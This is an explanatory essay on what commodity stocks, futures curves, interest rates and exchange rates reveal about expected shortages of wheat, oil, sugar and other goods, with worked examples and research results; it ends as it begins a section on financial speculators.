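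The FAO, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) and the International Grains Council (IGC) differ widely in their forecasts of wheat stocks at the end of the 2026/27 season. AMIS's *Market Monitor* (2026), from an information service run by ten international organizations, compares the three. The ratios in the last two rows are each body's forecast stocks divided by its own forecast of use.

| Wheat, end of 2026/27 | FAO | USDA | IGC |
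|---|---|---|---|
| World stocks (million tonnes) | 350.2 | 275.4 | 275.2 |
| Stocks in China | 157.4 | 120.8 | 133.4 |
| Stocks outside China | 192.8 | 154.6 | 141.8 |
| World stocks-to-use ratio | 44% | 34% | 33% |
| Ratio outside China | 29% | 23% | 21% |

The FAO's total is 75 million tonnes higher than the USDA's, and only about half of the difference is in China. The FAO expected world wheat stocks to grow during the season, while the other two expected them to shrink. For soybean stocks, the USDA's figure is 124.9 million tonnes and the FAO's is 71.9 million. AMIS attributes such gaps partly to differences in method.

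Leaving out China makes sense for a buyer elsewhere, since China rarely sells its reserves abroad. In 2008 it kept its substantial stocks at home, according to Wright. The wheat ratio for the rest of the world would then be about 21 percent on the IGC's numbers, barely above Wright's working minimum, but comfortably above it on the FAO's. Since Wright's 20 percent is also a rough estimate, nobody can be sure how close the wheat market is to a stock-out.

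In early December 2026, the FAO raised its forecast of total cereal stocks at the end of the season to a record 979.9 million tonnes, 5.2 million more than in November, as the Russian news agency Prime reported in *ФАО вновь повысила прогноз запасов зерновых на конец сезона* (2026). At the beginning of the year, the FAO expected the stocks-to-use ratio to reach its highest level since 2001. Stocks this large give some protection for next year but not for the next decade, because the large stocks of the early 2000s were gone by 2007.

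Even so, the FAO's chief economist, Maximo Torero Cullen, warned in December that cereal markets were "highly vulnerable to further shocks". The outlook was worse for rice than for wheat and maize. The FAO expected the rice harvest to fall by 2.5 percent, to less than people would consume, though stocks from earlier years should cover the difference.

Stocks can also be high worldwide but low in one country. In May 2026 the USDA predicted that American wheat stocks would fall by 18 percent over the coming season and that farmers would receive an average of $6.50 a bushel, $1.50 more than the season before. It attributed the price increase to the lower stocks-to-use ratio and a higher expected price of corn.

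### Goods that hardly keep

Fresh eggs last only weeks in a refrigerator. Even if everybody knew that half of all hens would die next winter, dealers could not buy eggs this spring to sell then. The spring price would depend only on how many eggs there were at the time and how many people wanted to eat them. Because eggs can't be kept until next year, their price behaves something like it would in a permanent stock-out, even when shops are full of them.

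An egg price can still be informative about the next few months. Hens start to lay at about five months old, so if disease has killed many of them, a buyer can infer that eggs will probably stay expensive until farmers have raised new ones. This inference comes from knowing about hens, and the same high price would not support it if the cause were a strike by lorry drivers.

Farmers who can't store a product can sometimes keep the animal instead. Cattle farmers who expect high beef prices may keep young cows for breeding rather than sell them for slaughter, which reduces the beef supply and raises today's price. Processing can have a similar effect, because fresh milk spoils but milk powder keeps. Milk powder prices rose by more than 5 percent in November 2026, which the FAO attributed mainly to strong imports and limited supplies, but also to concern about El Niño's possible effect on milk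 production in New Zealand.

Palm oil keeps long enough for expected shortages to affect its current price. Oil palms respond to dry weather with a delay, so AMIS expected poor rainfall in 2026 to reduce production mainly in late 2026 and 2027, and noted that prices might rise well before then. If palm oil spoiled as quickly as eggs, buyers could act on that forecast only by signing contracts for later delivery.

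Some goods keep well, but people can store only a limited amount of them. Wright's examples are water in a reservoir and petroleum above ground. Once the tanks are full, traders can't buy more oil to hold, however high a price they expect later. On 20 April 2020, when the pandemic had cut demand and storage was filling up, the American oil futures contract about to expire closed at minus $37.63 a barrel. Holders were paying others to take the oil, while oil for delivery a month later still cost about $20.

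## How well have futures prices predicted later prices?

When wheat stocks run out, news about the next harvest hardly moves the spot price, but it still moves the price for delivery next year. Anyone who wants a forecast then has to look at futures prices. For oil, *What Do We Learn from the Price of Crude Oil Futures?* (Alquist and Kilian, 2010) describes how the European Central Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the US Federal Reserve used futures in their forecasts and policy discussions. Crude oil futures have traded in New York since 1983, so economists can compare decades of these prices with what oil later cost.

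### The risk premium

The British economist John Maynard Keynes argued in 1930 that farmers who sell futures for less than the price they expect are in effect buying insurance from the speculators who take the other side.

Suppose everyone thinks wheat is equally likely to cost $5.30 or $7.30 a bushel at harvest, an average of $6.30. Farmers want to sell futures for 100 million bushels, and millers want to buy only 60 million. Speculators must buy the other 40 million, but at $6.30 they would take on risk with no average gain. At $6.24 they would either gain $1.06 or lose 94 cents a bushel, an average gain of 6 cents. The futures price is then 6 cents below the expected price, although nobody's expectations are wrong. If millers wanted to buy more than farmers wanted to sell, speculators would have to sell, and the futures price would be above $6.30.

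Reeve and Vigfusson (2011), in *Evaluating the Forecasting Performance of Commodity Futures Prices*, looked at who held futures in eight American markets between 2006 and 2011. The companies that grow, trade and process crops were almost always net sellers, as Keynes's argument requires. Energy companies' sales and purchases were closer to balanced, so we would expect a larger premium for crops than for oil. The premium should be modest in both, because speculators compete with one another and a miller who finds futures too expensive can buy wheat now and store it.

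Economists' estimates of the premium differ widely. Baumeister and Kilian (2016), in *A General Approach to Recovering Market Expectations from Futures Prices*, compared 17 ways of estimating it for oil, and the results for a single month differed by as much as $61 a barrel. They then subtracted each estimated premium from the futures price and checked which adjusted price came closest to what oil later cost. A model by Hamilton and Wu, which uses only the prices of futures for different delivery dates, was clearly the most accurate. It implies that the futures price for oil a year ahead was on average $12 below the price traders expected between January 2003 and January 2008, and on average $19 above it from February to September 2008.

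A weakness of this method is that it assumes the estimate that predicted best is also what traders believed. If traders in 2003 failed to foresee that oil would keep getting more expensive, the method would count their mistake as a risk premium. The best-predicting model also allows for a shift in the premium in January 2005, which nobody could have known about at the time. When Baumeister and Kilian removed the shift and used only the data available on each date, the adjusted forecasts were worse than the plain futures prices at every horizon from three months to a year. A version that used only data from after the shift did better, but over a short period.

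Reeve and Vigfusson also found, in a study of 15 commodities, that correcting futures prices for the premium made forecasts worse in nearly every case. They estimated the premium from the previous 30 months of data, and the corrections failed because these estimates were unstable. Forecasters therefore can't reliably remove the premium, even though they know futures prices contain one.

### An average of possible prices

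Even without a risk premium, the same futures price can result from very different odds. If oil for delivery in December costs $100, traders may all be confident that oil will cost about $100 then. Or they may think there is a 90 percent chance of $90 and a 10 percent chance of $190, which also averages $100 (0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 190). Then nobody thinks oil will cost $100, and the futures price will turn out either $10 too high or $90 too low.

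Option prices help to distinguish a market where traders are all sure of $100 oil from one where they see a 10 percent chance of $190. A call option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy at a stated price by a stated date. With a 10 percent chance of $190, an option to buy oil at $150 gains $40 one time in ten and is otherwise worthless, so it is worth about $4. An option to buy at $151 is worth about $3.90. If traders were all sure of $100, both options would be worth nothing. Someone who buys the first option and sells the second pays 10 cents and receives a dollar if oil ends up above $151, which implies that the chance of this happening is about 10 percent. Repeating the calculation at other prices gives the odds for the whole range.

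Option prices contain risk premiums too. A refiner who would go bankrupt at $190 might pay 15 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the price gets there, while believing that the chance is 10 percent. The odds of a disaster implied by option prices can therefore be higher than anyone believes they are.

Uncertainty can also affect the futures curve. In Alquist and Kilian's model of the oil market, buyers who become less sure of future supplies hold more oil as a precaution, so the spot price jumps and futures prices fall relative to it. In data from 1989 to 2003, they found a correlation of 81 percent between this gap and a separate estimate of precautionary demand made without futures prices. Steep backwardation, which usually reflects a present shortage, can therefore also be a sign that buyers are afraid of running out.

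### How to score a forecast

Economists usually compare futures prices with the no-change forecast, which says that oil at $80 today will still cost $80 next year.

Suppose oil costs $80 now, the futures price for a year ahead is $71, and a year later oil costs $74. A no-change forecast, which assumes oil will still cost $80, is wrong by $6, and the futures price is wrong by $3. In a second case, oil costs $60, the futures price is $61, and oil ends up at $68, so the errors are $8 and $7. Economists square the errors, which gives large mistakes more weight, and average them. The averages are 50 for the no-change forecast and 29 for futures. Dividing 29 by 50 gives an error ratio of 0.58, and a ratio below 1 means that futures did better. Many economists first take the square root of each average, which turns the errors back into dollars ($7.07 and $5.39) and gives a ratio of 0.76. A ratio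 of 0.58 in one study can therefore describe the same performance as 0.76 in another. The ratios below all use square roots. Alquist and Kilian, and Reeve and Vigfusson, published theirs without, so the figures given here are the square roots of their published ratios.

Alquist and Kilian tested oil futures from 1991 to early 2007. Three months ahead, futures were very slightly more accurate than a no-change forecast, which assumes the price will stay the same. A year ahead, they were less accurate, with errors 1.08 times as large (1.17 as published, using squared errors). These differences were small enough to be due to chance. Year-ahead futures got the direction of the price change right 54 percent of the time, and oil ended up costing an average of $4.01 a barrel more than the futures price. Professional forecasters did much worse than either, with year-ahead errors 1.28 times as large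 as those of the no-change forecast.

They did not test futures for more than a year ahead because so few people traded those contracts. Oil industry sources told them that one trader signing a couple of these contracts could move the price by several dollars in a day.

Prices can contain a forecast even when the ratio is near 1. When stocks are ample, merchants keep the futures price close to the spot price plus the cost of carry, so the futures price and the no-change forecast are nearly the same. Reeve and Vigfusson found that nickel futures for about a year ahead were within 5 percent of the spot price 73 percent of the time, because nickel is cheap to store relative to its value. Expectations about nickel affect today's price, so the no-change forecast reflects them too. Natural gas is difficult and dangerous to store, and its futures were within 5 percent of the spot price only 24 percent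 of the time.

### When the curve is steep

The comparison is more informative when futures and spot prices are far apart. Reeve and Vigfusson were the first to sort the results by this gap, using prices from 1990 to 2010. Over the whole period, futures did slightly better than the no-change forecast for most commodities. When oil for delivery in a year cost over 15 percent more than oil at the time, futures had 0.56 times the error of the no-change forecast. When it cost 5 to 15 percent less, they had 1.16 times the error. Many of these failures came between 2003 and 2005, when traders expected high oil prices to fall and they didn't.

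Haag and colleagues repeated the exercise in September 2026 for 12 commodities, with prices going back as far as 2005. They used futures for three months, six months and about a year ahead (eight months for crops), and left out months when the futures price was within 5 percent of the spot price. The table gives their error ratios against the no-change forecast. The median covers all 12 commodities and all three horizons.

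| Futures price compared with spot price | Median | US crude oil, a year ahead | Wheat, 3 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 15% below | 0.70 | 0.43 | 2.47 |
| 5 to 15% below | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.44 |
| 5 to 15% above | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.13 |
| At least 15% above | 0.74 | 0.72 | 1.37 |

Futures prices were much better than the no-change forecast when the futures curve was steep and barely better when it was flatter. When US crude was in steep backwardation, year-ahead futures had less than half the error of the no-change forecast. Copper and the other industrial metals hardly appear in the results because their futures prices seldom move far from the spot price.

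Wheat was the main exception. When wheat for delivery in three months was at least 15 percent cheaper than wheat now, assuming that the price would stay the same was far more accurate than using the futures price as the forecast. Wheat futures did better at eight months, with ratios between 0.75 and 0.97 in three of the four groups. Haag and colleagues do not explain the difference. Such steep wheat curves were probably rare, so one or two unusual episodes may account for the worst figures.

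Haag and colleagues also tried a forecast that assumes the latest price change will repeat. If oil has risen from $80 to $100 over the past year, this rule predicts that it will rise by another quarter, to $125. People often reason this way about scarcity. Futures were more accurate than this rule for nearly every commodity and horizon, and in steep backwardation the median ratio was 0.32. Futures had a much smaller advantage over a third rule, which assumes that part of the latest change will reverse, with medians from 0.74 to 0.99. This comparison somewhat favors the third rule, because Haag and colleagues used the full record, including prices that came after the forecasts, to estimate how much of a change usually reverses.

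Futures prices can predict better than a simple rule and still be inaccurate. Large gaps between futures and spot prices occur in wars and supply crises, when all forecasts are poor. For Brent, the main international grade of crude oil, each additional 10 percentage points between the futures and spot prices went with an increase of about 8 points in the error of the futures price and about 21 points in the error of the no-change forecast.

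### Are futures prices biased?

A forecast is unbiased if its errors average out to zero and it doesn't consistently predict changes that are too large or too small. To test this, Haag and colleagues compared the gap between futures and spot prices with the later change in the spot price. If futures prices are unbiased forecasts and wheat futures cost 10 percent more than wheat now, the price of wheat should rise by 10 percent on average. Over three months, the wheat price moved only about 2.2 percent for every 10 percent gap.

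Brent futures for a year ahead pointed in the right direction, but the spot price moved about twice as far as they implied. Even when the futures curve was flat, Brent rose by an average of 7 percent over the following year. Corn futures eight months ahead were much closer, with the spot price moving 10.7 percent for every 10 percent the futures implied.

Researchers tested whether futures prices were unbiased predictors of later prices for four energy products and three crops, at three horizons each. In 15 of the 21 cases they rejected the hypothesis that the price was unbiased, using a test that an unbiased price would fail one time in ten. A failure may be due to a risk premium or to traders' mistakes, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

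A biased forecast can also be more accurate than an unbiased one. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is biased, but it is more useful than one that is right on average and wrong by ten degrees each day. Gasoline futures failed the bias test at all three horizons, but they were more accurate than the no-change forecast in every group in which Haag and colleagues compared the two.

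Futures prices can be unbiased and still predict price changes poorly. *The Predictive Content of Commodity Futures* (Chinn and Coibion, 2010) covers 14 commodities from 1990 to 2009 and mostly finds no evidence of bias in energy futures. But the gap between futures and spot prices explained only 4 percent of the variation in oil price changes over the next three months, and 6 percent over the next year. For gasoline and natural gas, it explained about a quarter of the variation over a year. Gold and silver prices tended to move in the opposite direction from the one their futures implied.

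### Why the studies disagree

The results depend most on the years studied. Alquist and Kilian's oil data end in 2007, after several years in which the price kept rising and futures kept implying that it would stop. Baumeister and Kilian's data run to 2014 and include the 2008 crash, and the same kind of futures price did slightly better than the no-change forecast over that period. For US crude in steep backwardation, the ratio for a year ahead was 0.96 in Reeve and Vigfusson's data and 0.43 in Haag's. When Chinn and Coibion ran their test on one five-year window after another, most commodities failed it in some windows and passed in others.

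Chinn and Coibion also found less bias in markets with more trading, and less in almost all markets during the last five years of their data. They suggested that futures improve as more people use them, though people may also prefer to trade where prices are already reliable. The improvement did not last in Haag's data, where even heavily traded US crude failed at every horizon.

Reichsfeld and Roache disagree on the main point. In *Do Commodity Futures Help Forecast Spot Prices?* (2011), an International Monetary Fund working paper, they tested ten commodities at horizons of up to two years and found futures hard to beat, but no better when the curve was steep than when it was flat. Both results are fragile because steep curves are rare. Oil futures for a year ahead were more than 15 percent above the spot price in only 6 percent of Reeve and Vigfusson's months. Forecasts made in neighbouring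 months also share most of the same later events, so a few dozen observations may amount to only two or three independent tests. The newer results cover more crises and deserve more weight, but I would not treat a median of 0.70 as fixed.

### The oil peak of 2008

US crude closed at a record $145.29 a barrel on 3 July 2008, according to Dow Jones' *Front Month Nymex Crude Fell 0.38% to Settle at $96.09* (2026). Chinn and Coibion found that futures for delivery in three and six months then cost almost the same as oil for immediate delivery. By December the spot price had fallen to around $40, so futures prices and the no-change forecast had both been about $100 too high.

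One explanation is that traders drew the wrong conclusion from losing money between 2003 and 2005, when they had expected high oil prices to be temporary. *Learning in the Oil Futures Markets* models traders who estimate from experience how long price changes last, and concludes that by the spring of 2008 they thought the rise was probably permanent.

Baumeister and Kilian's preferred estimates suggest instead that traders expected prices to fall and that buyers paid a large premium for protection against a further rise. By these estimates, traders in June 2008 expected the spot price to fall from $134 to $100 over the next year. If this is right, the futures price was a poor guide to what traders believed. But $100 was also far too high, and Baumeister and Kilian found no sign that the market as a whole foresaw the collapse.

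The crude oil futures curve predicted prices better after the 2008 crash. In December 2008, oil for delivery in a year cost more than $55, above the spot price. Part of the gap reflected storage costs, since tanks on land were nearly full and traders were keeping oil in ships. The spot price did partly recover in the following months. Heating oil's spot price moves almost exactly with that of crude, but its futures curve sloped downward in early 2009 and did not predict the recovery, which Chinn and Coibion call puzzling.

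### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

US crude cost $67.02 a barrel on 27 February 2026, the day before war broke out between the United States, Israel and Iran. It reached $112.95 on 7 April, with the Strait of Hormuz effectively closed. By mid-April, oil for delivery in December had at times been as much as $40 cheaper than oil for May or June, according to CME Group (2026), and futures prices implied a price in the mid-$70s by the end of the year. CME Group's chief economist, Erik Norland, said that investors seemed to expect conditions to return to normal, and that such expectations change constantly.

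The price first fell faster than the curve had implied, to about $69.50 at the end of June. It then rose for four straight months, reaching $104.12 on 30 October (Dow Jones' *Front Month Nymex Crude Rose 15.15% This Month to Settle at $104.12* (2026)). In November it dropped again. The International Energy Agency expected oil supply to exceed demand in the fourth quarter, for the first time since the war began, because Middle Eastern exports were recovering (Dow Jones' *Crude Futures Post Back-to-Back Weekly Losses* (2026)). US crude closed at $83.21 on 19 November, the day before the December contract stopped trading (Eastmoney's *WTI原油期货结算价为83.21美元/桶 微跌0.06%* (2026)).

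The table compares these prices with two possible mid-April forecasts, about $75 from the futures curve and about $99 from assuming no change.

| Date in 2026 | US crude | Compared with $75 | Compared with $99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of June | $70 | $5 below | $29 below |
| End of September | $90 | $15 above | $9 below |
| 30 October | $104 | $29 above | $5 above |
| 13 November | $89 | $14 above | $10 below |
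| 19 November | $83 | $8 above | $16 below |

The futures curve's $75 forecast was for the end of the year, so the last row is the fairest test. In that row, futures were wrong by about half as much as the no-change forecast, close to what Haag and colleagues found for US crude in steep backwardation. Three weeks earlier, the no-change forecast would have looked far better.

In April some people thought traders were complacent, and past disruptions supported that view. CME Group notes that in 1973, 1979–80 and 1990, wars and political crises took 5 to 7 percent of the world's oil off the market, and prices rose by 120 to 200 percent. In 2026 about twice that share was off the market, but the spot price had risen by only 50 to 70 percent. Disruptions can also outlast their cause. Shipping through the Suez Canal dropped in late 2023 and never recovered, partly because insurers had withdrawn.

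CME Group also calculated the return since 1985 from holding the nearest oil contract only on days after the market had closed in backwardation. This would have gained about 5,250 percent before trading costs, or roughly 10 percent a year. Holding the contract only after days of contango would have lost 95 percent. CME Group concludes that traders tend to underestimate how long both shortages and gluts last. The gains could also be a risk premium paid to people willing to own oil in a crisis.

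CME Group suggests that prices may have risen less than in earlier crises because demand was weak, stocks were large, and governments were willing to sell their emergency reserves. The curve's forecast was also an average, so a price of $75 for December is compatible with a high chance of $65 and a small chance of $165. People who warned of a disaster in April may have disagreed with traders about the odds of a long closure rather than its effects. By the end of June, the price was below the one the curve had given for December in April. Somebody who bought December oil in April because traders seemed too calm would have been losing money at that point, but would have made about $8 a barrel by holding on until 19 November.

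The futures curve can also understate a present shortage for companies that need actual cargoes. The American contract is for oil delivered to Cushing, Oklahoma, and a refinery in Asia can't use that oil next week. When backwardation is steep, oil available immediately should cost more than even the nearest futures contract, which is usually for delivery the following month. On 30 November, Brent for January cost $95.93 a barrel and Brent for February $91.33, according to OPIS's *NYMEX Overview* (2026), so buyers paid $4.60 more to get oil a month earlier. American oil for January cost $83.52, over $12 less than Brent and only about a dollar more than American oil for February. A reader who followed only the American curve would have thought the shortage was nearly over, while buyers of Brent were still paying a large premium for early delivery.

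## How do interest rates change the signal?

The merchants in the wheat example paid 5 percent interest on the money tied up in their grain. If that rate changes, storing wheat becomes cheaper or more expensive, and today's price moves even though nobody has learned anything new about the next harvest.

Suppose again that people have 100 million tonnes this year and expect only 80 million next year. Storage still costs $10 a tonne, and the rows differ only in the interest rate.

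| Interest rate | Stored now (million tonnes) | Price now | Expected price next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.8 | $235 | $245 |
| 5% | 7.3 | $229 | $251 |
| 10% | 5.8 | $223 | $257 |
| 15% | 4.5 | $218 | $262 |

The same expected shortage raises today's price from $200 to $235 at zero interest, but only to $218 at 15 percent. Cutting the interest rate from 5 percent to zero adds $6. News that the next harvest will be 77 million tonnes instead of 80 million would also add $6, so someone who watches only the spot price can't tell a rate cut from a worse harvest forecast.

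Ordinary changes in the interest rate have a modest effect on today's price. A change of one percentage point moves it by about $1.20, or 0.5 percent, while a drop in the expected harvest from 90 to 80 million tonnes raises it by almost $20. After a bad harvest, when merchants store nothing, a small change in the interest rate does not affect the price.

Merchants care about the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. If bonds pay 6 percent a year and all prices, including the price of wheat, rise by 4 percent, a merchant who holds wheat instead of bonds gives up only about 2 percent a year.

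### Oil wells, bonds and building sites

Interest rates also affect how fast owners extract oil and ore. An owner who earns $60 by pumping a barrel now and invests the money at 5 percent will have $63 next year. Leaving the barrel in the ground makes sense only if the owner expects to earn more than $63 from it then. At 1 percent interest, the threshold is only $60.60. Lower rates therefore lead some owners to pump less, which raises today's price even though there is no less oil underground. Investors who earn little on bonds may also buy commodities instead.

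Cheap loans also increase demand for copper and steel, because people build more houses and buy more cars. In this case the higher price does reflect a present shortage, caused by higher demand rather than smaller supply.

Gouel, Ma and Stachurski (2023) added changing interest rates to the competitive storage model in *Interest Rate Dynamics and Commodity Prices*. In their simulations, a rise of one percentage point in the real rate lowers prices immediately, and prices take two to four years to recover. The fall is about three times as large when higher rates also weaken demand. Without the effect on demand, prices fall 1.7 times as much when supplies are fairly ample (the 75th percentile) as when they are fairly tight (the 25th), because merchants with larger stocks have more to sell.

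Stocks recover more slowly than prices in these simulations. When rates affect the market only through storage, stocks keep falling for more than a year and are still below normal after four years. The price can therefore return to normal while there is still less grain than usual in store to absorb a bad harvest. Over the long run, changes in rates hardly affect how variable prices are, since merchants later sell the extra stocks they bought when rates were low.

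### Frankel's overshooting model

The Harvard economist Jeffrey Frankel has argued for decades that interest rates have a much larger effect than the wheat example suggests. In his model, copper and wheat prices change within seconds, while wages and most shop prices change slowly. When a central bank tightens, inflation therefore doesn't fall at once, and the real interest rate rises for a while.

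Suppose the long-run real price of a tonne of copper is $10,000, and traders expect one-sixth of any gap between the actual and long-run price to close each year. Then the real interest rate rises by one percentage point. People will keep holding copper only if they expect to gain an extra 1 percent a year on it. The price therefore falls by about 6 percent, to $9,400, because closing one-sixth of the $600 gap brings a gain of $100, or about 1 percent, in the first year. Economists call this overshooting because the price falls below its long-run level and then slowly recovers.

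In symbols, with prices in logarithms,

real price − long-run real price = −(1/θ) × (real interest rate − c),

where θ is the share of the gap that people expect to close each year and c is the convenience yield minus storage costs and any risk premium. The smaller θ is, the longer holders expect to wait for the recovery and the larger the fall has to be. The wheat merchants only had to cover one year's interest, which is why one percentage point moved their price by so little.

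In *The Effect of Monetary Policy on Real Commodity Prices*, Frankel (2008) compared annual real commodity prices with real interest rates in the United States from 1950 to 2005. A real rate one percentage point higher went with a price about 6 percent lower on a typical commodity index, the source of the one-sixth in the copper example. The relation was negative for 19 of 23 individual commodities and statistically significant for 11. Sugar had the largest estimated drop, 14 percent, and wheat's was 9 percent. For oil and gold the relation was positive, though not significantly. The gold result is surprising because gold is cheap to store and people hold it mainly as an investment, so interest should matter a lot.

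A more serious problem is that Frankel found no stable relation between real interest rates and commodity prices after 1980, although the negative relation was significant for 1950 to 1979. Thomson and Summers, in a paper also called *The Effect of Monetary Policy on Real Commodity Prices*, argued that the original test did not allow for series that drift over time, which can appear related by accident. After correcting for this, they found that commodity prices rarely responded significantly to real interest rates.

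Frankel's measure of the real interest rate may also exaggerate the relation between real rates and commodity prices. He subtracted the past year's inflation from the interest rate. If an oil shortage raises inflation from 3 to 6 percent while the interest rate stays at 5 percent, the measured real rate falls from 2 percent to −1 percent. The shortage has then caused both the high commodity prices and the low measured real rate.

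### Is it really global demand?

Frankel (2013) ran a second test using monthly data up to 2012 in *Effects of speculation and interest rates in a "carry trade" model*. A real interest rate one percentage point higher was associated with real commodity price indices 3 to 7 percent lower. But the real interest rate explained only 4 percent of the variation in two of the four indices, and at most 25 percent in the others.

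Frankel also used a survey of more than 30 commodity forecasters to measure expected price rises. American companies held more crude oil when the expected rise was large relative to the interest rate, as the storage argument implies. The evidence on the oil price itself was weaker. Higher real interest rates went with lower oil prices, as expected, but the effect was no longer statistically significant when Frankel tried to correct for the possibility that prices were affecting stocks as well as stocks affecting prices. He called these results "disappointing".

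Lutz Kilian and Hicks instead attributed the high prices of the 2000s to strong growth in the world economy, particularly in China and other emerging countries. The Federal Reserve also cut real interest rates sharply between 2001 and 2004, so a comparison of rates and prices could make the effect of that growth look like an effect of low rates. Kilian and Zhou later found no effect of real interest rates on oil prices.

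Frankel replies that growth can't explain the last part of the boom. From August 2007, forecasters lowered their growth forecasts almost every month, but commodity prices rose faster for another year. He admits this is a single episode. Critics also point out that if low rates had raised prices through storage, stocks should have been unusually high in 2008, but they were not obviously so. Frankel answers that expected growth should have raised stocks too, so the objection counts against both explanations.

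Economic growth can also hide the effect of interest rates. In a boom, factories buy more copper and borrow more money, so copper prices and interest rates rise together. Prices and rates may also rise together when central banks raise rates because oil has become expensive. *The Monetary Policy–Commodities Nexus* (2026), a survey of the research, treats the influence as running in both directions. The raw correlation between rates and prices can therefore overstate the effect of rates in one decade and understate it in another.

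### Surprise rate decisions

One approach is to study only the unexpected part of a rate change. Frankel and Hardouvelis (1983), in *Commodity Prices, Overshooting, Money Surprises, and Fed Credibility*, looked at announcements of how much money was in circulation. When the figure was unexpectedly large, the prices of six commodities fell. This suggests that traders expected the Federal Reserve to correct the excess by tightening monetary policy, since prices should have risen if they had expected the extra money to cause inflation.

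Anzuini, Lombardi and Pagano (2013), in *The Impact of Monetary Policy Shocks on Commodity Prices*, used a statistical model in which each economic variable depends on the past values of all of them. They treated the part of the interest rate that the model couldn't explain as a surprise in monetary policy. An unexpected loosening by the Federal Reserve raised a broad commodity index and all its components. The effects were significant but not "overwhelmingly large".

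Miranda-Pinto, Pescatori and colleagues (2023), in the International Monetary Fund paper *Monetary Policy Transmission through Commodity Prices*, measured surprises in Federal Reserve policy by how much interest-rate futures moved in the half hour around each announcement. A rate rise can also reveal that the Federal Reserve thinks the economy is strong, which would raise commodity prices, so they used only surprises that moved interest rates and share prices in opposite directions. They then followed the daily prices of 39 commodities between 1990 and 2019.

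A surprise rise of 0.1 percentage points lowered prices by the following amounts at the largest point, usually two to four weeks later.

| Commodity group | Largest fall |
|---|---|
| Base metals, such as copper | 2.5% |
| Crude oil | 2.0% |
| Precious metals | 1.1% |
| Cereals | 0.8% |

Stocks of oil and most metals also typically fell, which fits the storage argument. However, the daily stock figures begin only in 2016, and the estimates are imprecise.

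These effects are far larger than Frankel's 6 percent for a whole percentage point, but we can't simply scale them up. The Federal Reserve raised its rate by more than five points between March 2022 and July 2023. If the price of oil had fallen 2 percent for every 0.1 points, it would have dropped by well over half, but it fell much less. Traders had expected most of the increases, and an unexpected rise of 0.1 points may change what they expect rates to be for years to come.

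Miranda-Pinto and colleagues suggest that central banks reduced inflation after 2021 partly by lowering commodity prices. Their data end in 2019, so this suggestion relies on estimates from earlier periods. The timing of the fall in food prices is also inconclusive. The FAO's food price index peaked in March 2022, the month of the Federal Reserve's first interest rate increase, and was 17.6 percent below that peak in November 2026, according to Reuters' *World food prices extend monthly fall in November* (2026). But March 2022 was also the first full month of the war in Ukraine, and prices would probably have fallen as grain exports recovered, regardless of interest rates.

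### The currency of the price

Higher American interest rates tend to make the dollar more valuable. Commodities priced in dollars then cost foreign buyers more in their own currencies, so they buy less and the dollar price falls. In the IMF paper, the surprise rise of 0.1 points raised the dollar by 0.4 percent, and this faded within a week. The dollar can therefore explain only a small part of the fall in metals and oil.

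A rate rise elsewhere can have the opposite effect. *ECB monetary policy and commodity prices* (Aliev and Kočenda, 2022) found that tightening by the European Central Bank raised commodity prices between 2001 and 2019, especially fuel and food prices, possibly because higher European rates weaken the dollar. The evidence is mixed, since the IMF paper found that surprise changes in European monetary policy affected only oil.

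A change in one large exporter's currency can also move a world price, as the weaker Brazilian real did with sugar in November 2026. Suppose a mill sells sugar for $400 a tonne when a dollar is worth 5 reais, and receives 2,000 reais. If the real loses 9 percent of its value, a dollar is worth about 5.5 reais, and the mill needs only about $364 a tonne to receive the same amount in reais. Brazil supplies more than half of the world's sugar exports, so when its mills rush to sell, the world price falls.

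In October the sugar price reached its highest level since December 2024, which the FAO (2026) attributed to worries about the Indian crop and rain that interrupted the Brazilian harvest. The real then fell 9 percent after Brazil's election, and mills took the chance to fix their sale prices, according to a trade newsletter (Weston, 2026). Sugar fell 9.7 percent in November, but its price in reais stayed about the same.

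Sugar prices fell while supply forecasts worsened. One forecasting firm nearly doubled its estimate of the 2026/27 sugar deficit, from 3.2 to 6.28 million tonnes. The US Department of Agriculture cut its forecast of world production to a seven-year low, according to Weston's *Sugar Prices Fall as Currency Pressure Offsets Tightening Supply* (2026). The currency did not cause all of the price drop, since Indian mills also produced more than twice as much sugar early in the season as they had a year before.

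### Telling the causes apart

A change in American interest rates affects the prices of all storable commodities, while a failed harvest mainly affects one crop and its substitutes. In November 2026, rice and milk powder became more expensive while maize and sugar became cheaper, so interest rates can't have been the main cause. When most prices do move together, the cause may be interest rates or world growth. Miranda-Pinto and colleagues separate these two causes by comparing industrial metals with gold, since factories use little gold. After a surprise rate rise, precious metals fell by 1.1 percent and base metals by 2.5 percent. By this comparison, weaker expected demand from industry would account for a little over half of the fall in base metals.

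An analyst should also check whether real interest rates moved. The yield on inflation-protected government bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, is a better measure than an interest rate minus last year's inflation. It is available daily, and a past oil shock doesn't distort it in the same way.

Stocks and futures prices help with a single commodity. In the wheat example, three different events raise today's price from $229 to $235.

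| What changes | Price now | Futures price for next year | Stored (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $229 | $251 | 7.3 |
| The interest rate falls from 5% to 0% | $235 | $245 | 8.8 |
| People expect 77 million tonnes next year, not 80 million | $235 | $257 | 8.7 |
| This year's harvest is 97 million tonnes, not 100 million | $235 | $257 | 5.7 |

Merchants store more both when interest rates fall and when they expect a shortage, so stocks alone can't show which has happened. The futures price can, because it falls when interest rates fall and rises when people expect a worse harvest. A present shortage also raises the futures price, but it reduces stocks.

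Real futures curves are harder to read because the convenience yield and the risk premium change as well. Between 2004 and 2006, the Federal Reserve steadily raised interest rates and the oil futures curve went from backwardation to contango, as the storage condition implies. But Frankel notes that most of the shift came suddenly, in early April 2005, and suggests that traders had quickly changed their minds about future oil prices.

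## Do financial speculators distort prices?

The oil futures curve moved into contango in 2005, as a new kind of investor was entering commodity markets. Pension funds and university endowments had lost money on shares between 2000 and 2002, and their advisers suggested holding commodities too. Most of these investors tracked an index, a fixed list of commodities in fixed proportions. An index fund buys futures for everything on the list. Before each contract expires, the fund sells it and buys one for a later month, so it never receives any oil or wheat.

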